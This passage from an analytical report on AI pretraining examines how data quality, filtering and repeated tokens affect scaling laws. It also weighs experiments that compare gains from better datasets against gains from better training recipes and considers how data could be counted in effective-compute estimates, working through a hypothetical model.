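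The language-modelling experiments used a small eight-layer model trained on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web text. Between 0% and 50% of the documents were corrupted by swapping half the tokens in each for random ones. The English–German translation experiments used a model with 133 million parameters, and half the tokens in the corrupted sentence pairs were blanked out. Each task took 63 runs, covering seven noise levels, three dataset sizes and three random samples.

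To translate Q into q, set the two data terms equal. This gives q^β = Q^γ, so q = Q^(γ/β).

| Task | β | γ | γ/β | q if half the samples are corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| Language modelling, tested on other data | 0.391 | 0.337 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

In language modelling, q is almost equal to Q. Training on 10 billion tokens with half the documents corrupted was about as effective as training on 5 billion clean tokens, so the corrupted documents contributed almost nothing, even though half their tokens were intact. Deleting them would give the same loss with half the compute.

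The theories that Subramanyam and colleagues cite are about the effective number of tokens, which is D × Q^(γ/β) in their scaling law. The exponent to compare with theory is therefore γ/β, or 1.01, which is what their own argument for simple additive noise predicts. They instead use γ, and because it is well below 1, they say that effective data shrinks more slowly than quality and that models are more robust than theory predicts. Only the translation result shows clear robustness.

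They also conclude that A/N^α and E don't vary with Q, because the added loss closely follows the predicted pattern. That fit supports the claim that the sum of the two terms is constant. But the experiments used only one model size per task, so they can't show that noise affects larger models in the same way, and the compute-multiplier result depends on that.

### Whether injected noise stands in for bad data

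Swapping random tokens into documents doesn't change the mix of subjects, but real filters do, because spam and shopping pages differ from encyclopedia articles in topic and style as well as cleanliness. Subramanyam and colleagues used another model to measure the meaning of documents and found that it drifts steadily further from the original as noise increases. This shows that the noise destroys meaning, but not that the noised documents resemble ordinary bad web text. Their scale also stops at Q = 1, which stands for C4 itself, while developers mostly want to know what they would gain from data better than C4.

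Mohri and colleagues found that the same artificial junk text can hurt a small model and help a larger one. They took 670 million tokens of raw web text and added either strings of random letters or real documents with the words shuffled. Both additions hurt a model with 15 million parameters. At 330 million parameters, models trained on most of the mixtures with shuffled documents overtook the model trained on the web text alone after about 11 billion training tokens, or some 16 passes over the original pool. Shuffled documents still contain information about which words occur together, and the larger model could apparently use it.

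Random noise is a poor model of false statements in training data. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough sentences naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn that falsehood. In a brief check of web pages related to exam questions, they found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it.

I would treat the language-modelling result as good evidence about random corruption in small models, and as weak evidence about what a filter does.

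### What a repeated token is worth

Filtering also leaves less text. If the invented model's developer keeps the best 10% of a pool of 10 trillion tokens, training on 12 trillion tokens takes 12 passes over the remaining 1 trillion.

The standard estimate of what those passes are worth comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. A few repeats did little harm. Their largest model ended with a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. They replace D in the scaling law with an effective number of tokens:

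D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. D′ can't exceed about 16 times U, however long the training runs. For 12 passes over 1 trillion unique tokens, R is 11 and D′ is about 8.8 trillion.

In this formula extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that too much repetition raises the loss, especially in larger models. They count repeated tokens in full and add a penalty for overfitting, which in its simplest form is

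P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. To test a more detailed version, they trained the model that each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.7 billion | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

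How much repeated data harms performance also depends on the other training settings. Strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut the coefficient P by about 70%, although it made single-pass training slightly worse.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared runs on repeated data directly with runs on fresh data. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. For the invented model, which has 120 tokens per parameter, that is 8.5 passes. The model makes twelve, so the whole run would be worth less than 6.5 trillion fresh tokens.

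Their separate formula for the added loss gives a much larger penalty at this scale: 0.022 bits per byte, or roughly 0.06 in the units of the Chinchilla formula if a token averages four bytes. The invented model's entire data term is only 0.089, so 12 passes would be equivalent to about 2 trillion fresh tokens. Both formulas come from models with at most 361 million parameters, trained without weight decay, and they evidently diverge when extrapolated to a model nearly 300 times larger. The published laws therefore make the 12 trillion tokens equivalent to anywhere from about 2 trillion to 8.8 trillion fresh tokens.

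Larger models tolerate less repetition when the amount of unique data is fixed, but not necessarily when it grows with the model. With 1 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique data grew in proportion to the model, the best number for web text stayed near 4. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a compatible result from linear regression theory and experiments on language models.

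The effect of repeating data also depends on the kind of text. After 16 passes, a small model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest loss, while one trained on books had not got worse. A filter that selects very uniform text might therefore lose its advantage after fewer repeats. But when Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered collection of educational pages, overfitting began after a similar number of repeats.

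*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes a law with separate terms for too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. The law can also include the price of data. As data becomes more expensive, the recommended dataset gets smaller and the recommended number of passes over it increases.

### How much text to keep

Filtering helps if the gain from a higher q exceeds the loss from repeating data. The table applies the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues to the 10-trillion-token pool. The last column gives the q, relative to the unfiltered pool, at which the gain and the loss are equal.

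| Share kept | Passes | Worth in fresh tokens, before quality | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 | 12.0 trillion | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 11.7 trillion | 1.03 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 10.9 trillion | 1.10 |
| 10% | 12 | 8.8 trillion | 1.36 |
| 5% | 24 | 6.4 trillion | 1.88 |

If the best 10% has a q of 2, the 12 passes are worth 17.6 trillion tokens from the unfiltered pool. With the model size unchanged, that is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.45 instead of 2. If the 12 passes are worth only 6.5 trillion fresh filtered tokens, the gain nearly disappears, and if they are worth only 2 trillion, filtering this heavily is a mistake.

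The break-even point also depends on the length of training. For a run of 1.2 trillion tokens, keeping 10% of the pool loses almost nothing, because the developer repeats little text. For a run of 120 trillion, the filtered text reaches its maximum of 16 trillion while the full pool counts as 88 trillion, so q would have to be 5.5 to break even.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this dependence on models that match images with captions. They started from 128 million image–caption pairs. After 128 million training samples, a model trained on the roughly 10% of pairs kept by a popular filter did much better than one trained on all of them. After 450 million samples, it did worse, having seen each pair about 35 times. Of the shares they compared, keeping 10% of the pairs worked best for runs of up to 100 million samples, 20% for runs of up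 to 350 million, and 30% for longer runs.

*InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines quality and repetition in one scaling law for language models. It sorts web text into six bands by classifier score and assumes that a token's value falls by a constant factor from each band to the next. The fitted factor is 0.4, so a token from the top 5% is worth about 2.5 tokens from the next band until repetition reduces its value. The law predicted results for models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%.

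With a 500-billion-token pool, its best recipe for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens takes 76% of those tokens from the top quality band. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, the share falls to 40%. The larger run uses more varied data but still repeats the top band about 16 times, compared with 9 times for the smaller run.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by how similar they are to benchmark tasks. The best share to keep grew with compute, as C^0.25 in one pool of web text and as C^0.14 in another. The predicted shares are 30% and 10%, respectively, at 10^23 FLOP, and nearly 90% and 18% when both trends are extended to the invented model's compute, so a rule fitted to one pool is of little use for another. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested a classifier-based filter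 at several scales and found no clear trend after allowing for noise in the results.

Mohri and colleagues ask which data is best when compute doesn't matter. On their 670-million-token pool, raw web text eventually beat all five filters they tried, including one that kept only 2.1% of the text. The training required grew quickly with the size of the pool. For a model with 1 billion parameters, raw text beat a standard filter after about one pass on the smallest pool, but only after about ten on a pool of 10 billion tokens. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they project that filtering stops helping near 10^30 FLOP. This is not a reason to stop filtering now, because 10^30 FLOP is about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4 and the projection extends the pool size 24,000-fold.

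Current practice fits the middle of this range. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four passes over about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, because their developers had found that this could work better than one pass over a larger, lower-quality dataset.

Scoring the text also takes compute. Running a 1-billion-parameter classifier over the 10-trillion-token pool takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.3% of the hypothetical model's training compute. Scoring it with a 100-billion-parameter model would take 28%.

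### If better data changes the slope

A constant q shifts the loss curve sideways. If better data raises the exponent β instead, the data's value grows with scale, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. Suppose a new dataset raises β from 0.28 to 0.30 and matches the reference dataset at 1 billion tokens. The new dataset is then worth 1.4 reference tokens per token at 100 billion tokens and 2.0 at 12 trillion.

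A lower floor has a similar effect. On a fixed test, E could differ between datasets if one of them lacks a subject that the test covers, since no amount of training on that dataset would teach the subject. If better data lowered E by 0.02, the compute-equivalent gain would be about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and 2.3 at the invented model's compute. The gain would be undefined for losses below the reference dataset's floor of 1.69.

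Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that discarding the right examples could change the shape of the scaling curve. Under a power law, each halving of the error requires multiplying the dataset by the same factor. They showed in theory that, with an ideal ranking of examples, the error could fall exponentially, so each halving would require adding the same number of examples. In tests on image classifiers, the error did fall faster than a power law. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) counters that score-based pruning fails when it keeps 30% of the data or less, where the benefit should be largest.

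Goyal and colleagues also make the exponent depend on data quality. In their fits, error falls as the number of samples to the power −0.18 for the best tenth of the image–caption pairs and −0.10 for the worst group they tested. They argue that an effective number of samples can't describe a mixture of such groups. The exponent weakens as data is repeated, and after the fourth pass the best group was worth less per sample than fresh data from the worst group.

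There is some evidence that filtering data changes the slope for language models too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes text on a chosen subject so that the model stays bad at it. On that subject, loss fell more slowly with compute after filtering, so the compute-equivalent gain was below 1 and kept shrinking as models grew. This is an extreme case because the filter targets the same subject that the test covers. Ordinary quality filters may change the slope much less.

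## Experiments that measure data against algorithms

Estimates of software progress usually combine the gains from better algorithms and better data. In August 2025 Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data, but he offered no experiment to support this. A year later two writers ran an experiment on small language models. They found that six years of better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest training runs used about 700,000 times less compute than the invented model.

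### Millidge's case for data

Millidge argues that methods have changed little. He says Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's data. He makes one large exception for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and for mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on more carefully chosen text. Both also depend heavily on data. He thinks other changes, such as the Muon optimiser, matter much less.

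Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, and he believes most of it came from the big AI labs. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the simulated environments in which models practise tasks.

Millidge compares the rise in models' benchmark scores to the Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century. Older models learned from nearly raw web text, while newer ones learn from text chosen or written to teach the skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge.

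This raises the worry that models improve only on what developers train them for, leaving a gap between benchmarks and real use. Millidge told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he thinks such a gap is unlikely to last, because models already carry over some of what they learn in reinforcement learning.

The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 is only suggestive because, as Millidge says, Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better. Training on more tokens takes more compute, so part of the improvement isn't software progress. The spending figures show what companies expect from data, which may differ from what they get. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that paying experts to write and label data drives much of the progress. He thinks progress would be less than 25% slower if each company had held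 that spending at about $100 million a year, since labs spend much more on researchers and experiments. His doubt is about buying data, so research into how to select and process it could still matter a great deal.

Millidge proposed testing whether data or algorithms matter more by using a 2022 training recipe and a 2025 one, each once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data, with compute held fixed. He said he would bet heavily that the datasets matter more.

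### What loss-based results leave out

An early version of a paper by Gundlach and colleagues attributed all but a factor of about 3 of the estimated 22,000-fold gain to algorithms. The remaining factor of 3 is not necessarily the contribution of data, or even an upper limit on it, although some readers thought this work had already settled how much data contributed.

Alex Fogelson, a co-author, rejected the first reading, saying that the paper doesn't claim data must fill the gap or try to explain improvements in ability more broadly. It measures gains as differences in the compute needed to reach a given loss, and the link between loss and performance on real tasks is poorly understood.

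The second reading fails for a similar reason. The 22,000-fold estimate also comes from prediction error on fixed collections of text, so it may have missed much of the effect of better data on a model's abilities. If neither figure captures that effect, the gap between them can't set an upper limit on it. The gap also grew from a factor of about 3 to 6.5 in the current version of the paper, without any new measurement of data. Gundlach and colleagues leave data out of their total of 3,360× because they consider the published estimates too uncertain.

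### Seven years of recipes and datasets

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked an open training recipe and a public dataset that represented the state of the art. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP per run. At 40% utilisation, one H100 would finish the largest run in about seven hours.

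| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo 2, with a newer optimiser, normalisation, activation functions and more |
| Dataset | OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted | Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger selection from the whole web |

The datasets differ in selection method as well as size. OpenWebText used Reddit votes to find good pages. Ultra-FineWeb trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model's performance.

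Loss isn't a fair way to rank datasets, so Patel and Han used OLMES, a combined score from ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They repeated runs with different random seeds because such scores are noisier than loss.

At 10^19 FLOP, the gain was 12.0× from data and 3.7× from the recipe. Patel and Han summarise the ratio of these gains as 3.24 times more efficiency from data. Because the gains multiply, comparing their logarithms gives a fairer split of about 66% for data and 34% for the recipe.

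### Reading the multipliers off the curves

Each multiplier is a compute-equivalent gain, the horizontal distance between two curves of score against compute. The curves come from different datasets for the data gain and different recipes for the model gain.

Under Gundlach and colleagues' definition, a data gain of 12.0 at 10^19 FLOP means that a model trained on the 2025 data needs only 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP to match one trained on the 2019 data with 10^19 FLOP. The matching figure for the recipe is 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP. All of these budgets lie within the range of the experiment. Starting from a 10^19 FLOP run on the new data would be riskier, because matching it with the old data would take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, well beyond the largest budget tested.

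Small errors in the scores become large errors in the gain. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to the score. An error of one point then changes the gain by 26%, and an error of two points by 58%. If the curve is flatter, the same errors change the gain more. The figure of 12.0 is therefore less exact than it looks, although noise of this size would not reverse the ranking of data and models.

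### Do the two gains multiply?

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and models are mostly independent, so a better recipe doesn't need a particular dataset to be useful. Their evidence is that an additive formula, with one effect for the dataset and one for the recipe, explains 88% of the variance in the scores.

If the gains were also fully independent in compute, changing both together should give 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. But Patel and Han put the joint gain at 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years. They don't make this comparison. In the table, 12.0×, 3.7× and 1.57× are their figures, and the other figures are calculated from these.

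| | Over six years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe alone | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Product of the two | 44× | 1.88× |
| Both together | 15× | 1.57× |

If the joint figure is right, switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cuts training compute by only a further factor of 1.25 for someone who already has the 2025 data.

The gains from better data and a better recipe can add up in the scores even when their combined compute multiplier is smaller than the product of the separate ones. This can happen if the curve of score against compute gets steeper. Suppose better data adds 10.8 points, a better recipe adds 5.7, and the two together add 16.5. If ten times the compute adds 10 points throughout, the separate gains are equivalent to 12× and 3.7× the compute, and the joint gain to about 45×. But the joint comparison covers a wider range of scores. If ten times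 the compute adds an average of 14 points over that range, the 16.5 points are equivalent to only 15× the compute.

A steepening curve is plausible at this scale, because very small models score little better than chance on multiple-choice questions until they have learned enough to pick out right answers.

The other explanation is that the effects overlap, which an 88% fit is too loose to rule out. The four corner combinations have gains of 1×, 3.7×, 12× and 15×, so multiplying the two separate gains overstates the joint gain threefold. An additive formula on a logarithmic scale still explains 94% of the variance among these four, because most of the variance comes from the large effect of data.

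Some of the gap may also come from the method, because an annual rate fitted through several years may not match a direct comparison of the first and last years. The joint figure is safer for a forecast, since developers adopt new data and new recipes together. Gundlach and colleagues also found that multiplying separate gains overestimated the total when they tested combinations of algorithmic changes.

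The joint rate is much slower than the 3× to 20× a year from studies of released models. It is close to the 1.7× a year that Steven Byrnes estimated for better algorithms and data in nanochat, the small model that matches GPT-2. Patel and Han left out post-training, used only public recipes and data, and covered only the period after the switch to Transformers. They also trained with little compute, so methods that help mainly at scale contributed little. The slow rate suggests that much of the progress measured in the other studies came from sources these experiments left out, but it doesn't refute the faster estimates.

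### DataComp-LM and the older web datasets

Earlier work also held the training recipe fixed and changed only the data. In DataComp-LM, a testbed released in 2024, researchers compete to build the best dataset. The testbed supplies 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with training recipes and 53 tests. Participants can remove duplicates, filter the text or change the mix of sources, and their results are comparable because they use the same recipes.

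Gundlach and colleagues interpret the results as showing that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency at budgets between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. The testbed's own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, does much better, with a claimed gain of 10×.

Mohri and colleagues applied the stages of the DCLM-Baseline filter to a sample of the same web text. The table shows how much text was left after each stage. The first three rows show separate filters applied to the raw text, and the last two show combinations of several steps.

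| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that are not duplicates and that a quality classifier rates highly | 2.1% |

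The full DCLM-Baseline dataset has about 3.8 trillion tokens. The invented model would need just over three passes through it to reach 12 trillion. That much repetition should do little harm.

These results fit those of Patel and Han reasonably well. Simple rules produced datasets of similar value, and the large gain came when people began to select text with a classifier. DataComp-LM also gives some evidence that the data gain isn't confined to tiny models, because its budgets were 10 to 1,000 times as large as Patel and Han's biggest. But the 10× and 12.0× multipliers use different reference datasets, so comparing them can't show whether the gain changes with scale.

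Patel and Han compared Ultra-FineWeb directly with OpenWebText and got 12.0×. Gundlach and colleagues now cite that result as a sign that newer datasets could have a larger effect than the older ones in DataComp-LM.

Multipliers from companies that sell data curation need more caution, because the seller chooses both the baseline and the tests. DataComp-LM needs some caution too, because one of the 23 institutions behind it, DatologyAI, sells data curation. But more than half of the institutions are universities, and the testbed is public, so other people can repeat the comparison.

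### Would a larger model gain as much?

Patel and Han suspect that their data gains would shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a great deal. A large model may be able to learn from almost anything useful in its data and ignore the rest.

Mohri and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this argument, using a linear model that must learn several unrelated tasks, some useful and some not. The model's rank limits how many independent patterns it can represent. If the rank is at least the number of tasks, the model can learn them all and the useless ones do no harm. If the rank is lower, the model can't learn every task, and it may learn a frequent useless one instead of a useful one. A Transformer is far more complicated, but their experiments show similar behaviour.

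Raw web text was the worst of the six datasets in those experiments at low compute, but it eventually beat all five filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better on raw text than on four of the five filtered versions. A multiplier measured only at low compute would have been correct there, but would have wrongly implied that filtering helps in a longer run with a larger model. However, the reversal came after many passes over a limited pool of text, so part of it reflects a shortage of filtered text rather than the size of the model.

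Developers can face the same shortage. Patel and Han say that frontier models train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data, so a strict filter would force dozens of passes over the same text.

Dataset size has an effect in the opposite direction. The better datasets in this experiment are also larger, but small runs can't benefit from the extra data. By the Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model at 10^19 FLOP trains on roughly 7 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText's 9 billion are enough for a full run.

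OpenWebText would be far too small to train a model at the scale of the invented one. Reaching 12 trillion tokens would take more than 1,300 passes over its 9 billion tokens. Under the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues for repeated text, those tokens can never be worth more than about 144 billion fresh ones. That limit alone would leave 0.31 of avoidable loss, nearly twice the 0.16 that the invented model has from all sources. No amount of compute would make up the difference, so the gain from newer data would be undefined.

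The value of cleaner text may therefore fall as models grow, while the value of a larger supply rises. A single figure for "data progress" combines these two effects.

### Why the recipe may deserve more credit

The 3.7× figure for models probably also understates what model research achieved. Patel and Han say this research mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, rather than saving compute. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and communication between chips can become too slow. Someone who trains a small model for a few hours on one chip has none of these problems, so the solutions help them little.

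Millidge, whose argument about data started this debate, takes a similar view of model design in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). He thinks it is naive to see architecture research mainly as a search for tweaks that lower the loss slightly. This fits with his claim about data, because new designs may have made huge training runs possible while better data determined how much a model learned from each operation.

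Limited tuning adds more uncertainty, because Patel and Han could not search for the best settings for every combination of recipe, dataset and budget. The gain from newer recipes would look too small if the OLMo 2 recipe, which was written for models with billions of parameters, has settings that suit small models badly, and too large if the GPT-2 recipe was the worse tuned. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could speed up a standard baseline by up to a factor of two, which is more than half of 3.7 on a logarithmic scale.

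### What the benchmarks reward

Dataset developers often choose between filters by training small models on each version of the data and comparing benchmark scores. The text they select raises those scores partly because it teaches useful knowledge and partly because it resembles the benchmark questions. The link is quite direct in Ultra-FineWeb, whose classifier is meant to find text that improves benchmark performance. OpenWebText used only Reddit votes to select text.

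The gain can still be real. A page that explains photosynthesis clearly may help a model with both a school science question and a real user's question. But tests of this kind don't measure knowledge that a filter removes, such as slang, minor local history or the contents of old forums. The earlier finding that classifier filters can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on good text suggests that the effect occurs in practice.

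The difficulty of the tests also affects the results. Models trained with 10^19 FLOP can't do advanced mathematics or long programming tasks, so Patel and Han had to use easy questions. A dataset that helps a small model recall simple facts might do little for a large model that can already recall them, while other data, such as worked proofs, might help only the large model.

### Synthetic data and distillation

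Neither DataComp-LM nor Patel and Han's experiment shows how much a developer could gain by generating new text, which Patel and Han consider a crucial open question. The supply of human writing grows slowly and a fixed collection can be improved only so far, so progress from data could stall unless synthetic text can extend it. Patel and Han see no particular reason to expect this.

Distillation can make such gains look large. According to Epoch AI, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of roughly 30× if the teacher's compute is left out. But the two models together used 1.03 times as much compute as BERT alone, so training the first student saved no compute. A developer does save compute if they already have the teacher or train many students from it.

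Gains like this could explain why the models that companies release appear to improve much faster than Patel and Han's. Epoch AI isn't sure, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. But it thinks better data explains recent progress more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

### What a larger test would have to show

Concluding that the data gain still exceeds the model gain at the frontier requires a very long extrapolation. At 10^19 FLOP the data gain is 3.24 times the model gain. If that ratio fell by 18% with each tenfold increase in compute, it would reach 1 at the scale of the invented model. Over the hundredfold range that Patel and Han tested, the same drift would lower the ratio by only a third, which would be hard to distinguish from noise.

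A test at 10^22 FLOP would narrow this down considerably. One run of that size takes about 7,000 H100-hours, so testing all four combinations of old and new recipes with old and new data would take 28,000. That is less than 1% of what the invented model needs. The researchers would also have to repeat the test at several smaller budgets to show whether the gains grow, shrink or stay the same as compute increases, and tune each combination separately. They should report the joint gain directly, so that readers don't have to multiply the separate gains.

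The old dataset would need to be bigger than OpenWebText. One option is to process web pages collected by 2019 with the methods of that time, producing as many tokens as the newer dataset has. Any remaining difference would then come from quality, not quantity. A separate comparison with the original small dataset would show the effect of the larger supply.

Choosing the tests is harder. A fixed text that resembles neither dataset would avoid favouring one of them, and OpenAI's record of loss on its own codebase shows that a single text can be used for years. But the 13 models behind the recent acceleration that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham describe differ in compute, data and methods, so the record can't separate their effects. OpenAI could learn much more by training a model with an old recipe on new data and measuring its loss on the same text.

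Loss on one kind of text would still not measure many abilities, so the experiment would also need benchmarks written after the datasets were built. Training every model briefly on the same practice questions before testing would reduce the advantage of data that merely resembles an exam. If the datasets include synthetic data, the researchers would have to report the compute used to generate it, including the samples they discarded. Otherwise, a gain credited to data could come from another model's computation.

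## Building one measure that includes data

A researcher can account for better data in effective compute in three ways. The first is to treat data as part of the recipe and report one combined gain. The second is to multiply training compute by separate factors for algorithms and data. The third is to measure the model's ability and work out how much compute a reference recipe would need to match it. The table applies each method to the invented model, using made-up measurements.

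| Design | Measurements needed | Who can make them | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gain for the whole recipe | Performance of the old and new recipes, each with its own data | The developer; outsiders only roughly | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Separate factors | Performance of every combination of old and new | Anyone with both recipes, both datasets and enough chips | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| Reading back from ability | Test scores for the model and for a reference family | Anyone who can use the model | 2.8 to 6.8 × 10^25 |

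All three rows describe the same model, with 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and a true gain of 5. The 5.4 × 10^25 figure is wrong, and it comes from the design that seems most informative.

### One gain for the whole recipe

A developer can measure the combined gain from data and algorithms by comparing the old recipe on the old data with the new recipe on the new data. Data then doesn't need its own unit. The comparison also captures any interaction between data and algorithms, because both change together.

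Forecasters often use this design because it is simple. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), for example, multiplies pretraining compute by a single coefficient that represents both algorithmic and data progress.

Outsiders rarely have the old and new datasets, so they estimate the gain as whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital. This residual also includes errors, such as wrong compute figures. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated it for 809 models, with a separate effect for each developer. They found that compute explains 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier, and that developers' own techniques matter much more below the frontier. A developer's effect could come from its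 data, its algorithms or anything else it does differently.

A single figure for the gain therefore doesn't show whether a developer can repeat it. If most of the invented model's factor of 5 came from a one-off clean-up of web text, the developer can't get that part of the gain again with next year's model. The source of the gain also affects how easily competitors can catch up, since they may be able to reproduce an algorithm from a paper but not a private dataset.

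### Separate factors for algorithms and data

Beren Millidge proposed modelling progress as compute, algorithms and data in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. The obvious formula is

effective compute = training compute × algorithm factor × data factor

Suppose the invented model's developer tests each change separately against the reference recipe. The new algorithms give a gain of 2.5 on the old data, and the new data gives a gain of 3 with the old algorithms. Multiplying the two gains gives 7.5, but the measured gain from both changes together is 5.

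| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithms | 1 | 3 |
| New algorithms | 2.5 | 5 |

The formula overstates effective compute by half, possibly because the two changes partly solve the same problem. For instance, an optimiser that handles noisy text well helps less after a filter has removed most of the noise. Patel and Han's experiment shows the same pattern on a larger scale, with separate gains that multiply to about 44 and a joint gain of about 15. Changes can also reinforce each other, and then the product would be too low.

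The developer can repair the formula by adding an interaction factor of 5/7.5, or about 0.67. But this requires measuring the joint gain, which already gives the effective compute. The separate factors are then useful only for explaining where the gain came from, and that split depends on the order in which they are counted. If the algorithms are counted first, they account for a factor of 2.5 and the data for 2. If the data is counted first, it accounts for 3 and the algorithms for 1.67. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale gives 2.04 for algorithms and 2.45 for data, which multiply to 5.

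Some changes don't fit in either category. Millidge describes reinforcement learning as partly a data breakthrough, because it began to work once pretrained models were good enough to succeed at some tasks and receive rewards.

Published splits are often guesses. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that nanochat's 40-fold gain over GPT-2 from better algorithms and data could be 5× from algorithms and 8× from data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so a smaller factor for data would mean a larger one for algorithms.

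### Reading compute back from ability

The third design starts from a combined benchmark score, such as the index that Ho and colleagues built. Within a family of models trained by one recipe, they assume that

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

The constant k is the slope and b reflects the quality of the recipe. Solving for compute gives the amount that the reference recipe would need:

reference compute = e^((ability − b)/k)

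Suppose the invented model, before reinforcement learning, scores 0.27 units higher than the reference recipe would with the same compute. The gain is then e^(0.27/k), where k is the slope for the reference family. The average slope for the three Llama families was 0.168, which gives a gain of 5. The slopes of the individual families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which give gains of 9.5 and 3.9. This uncertainty comes entirely from the reference family and would remain even if the new model's score were exact.

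A big practical advantage of this design is that an outsider can find the new model's effective compute by testing it, without knowing its training compute. The outsider needs the training compute only to calculate the gain.

However, the score doesn't show whether the improvement came from better data, better algorithms, extra training or longer answers. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could look for models that perform better than their declared compute would predict. By that test, the invented model's developer would seem to have under-reported its compute fivefold, even though it had only used better methods and data.

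For most purposes, a single gain for the whole recipe is the best headline figure. When the developer publishes little, an estimate based on the model's ability is the best substitute. Separate factors are worth reporting only with the whole grid.

### Synthetic data as compute and as quality

Synthetic data takes compute to generate and also improves the training data, so it can be counted twice in effective compute. The developer of the invented model used 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate text, which brings the total with pretraining to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying this total by the gain of 5 gives 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which counts the synthetic text twice because the 5 already includes its benefit. The model still performs like a reference model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain on the larger total is 3.75.

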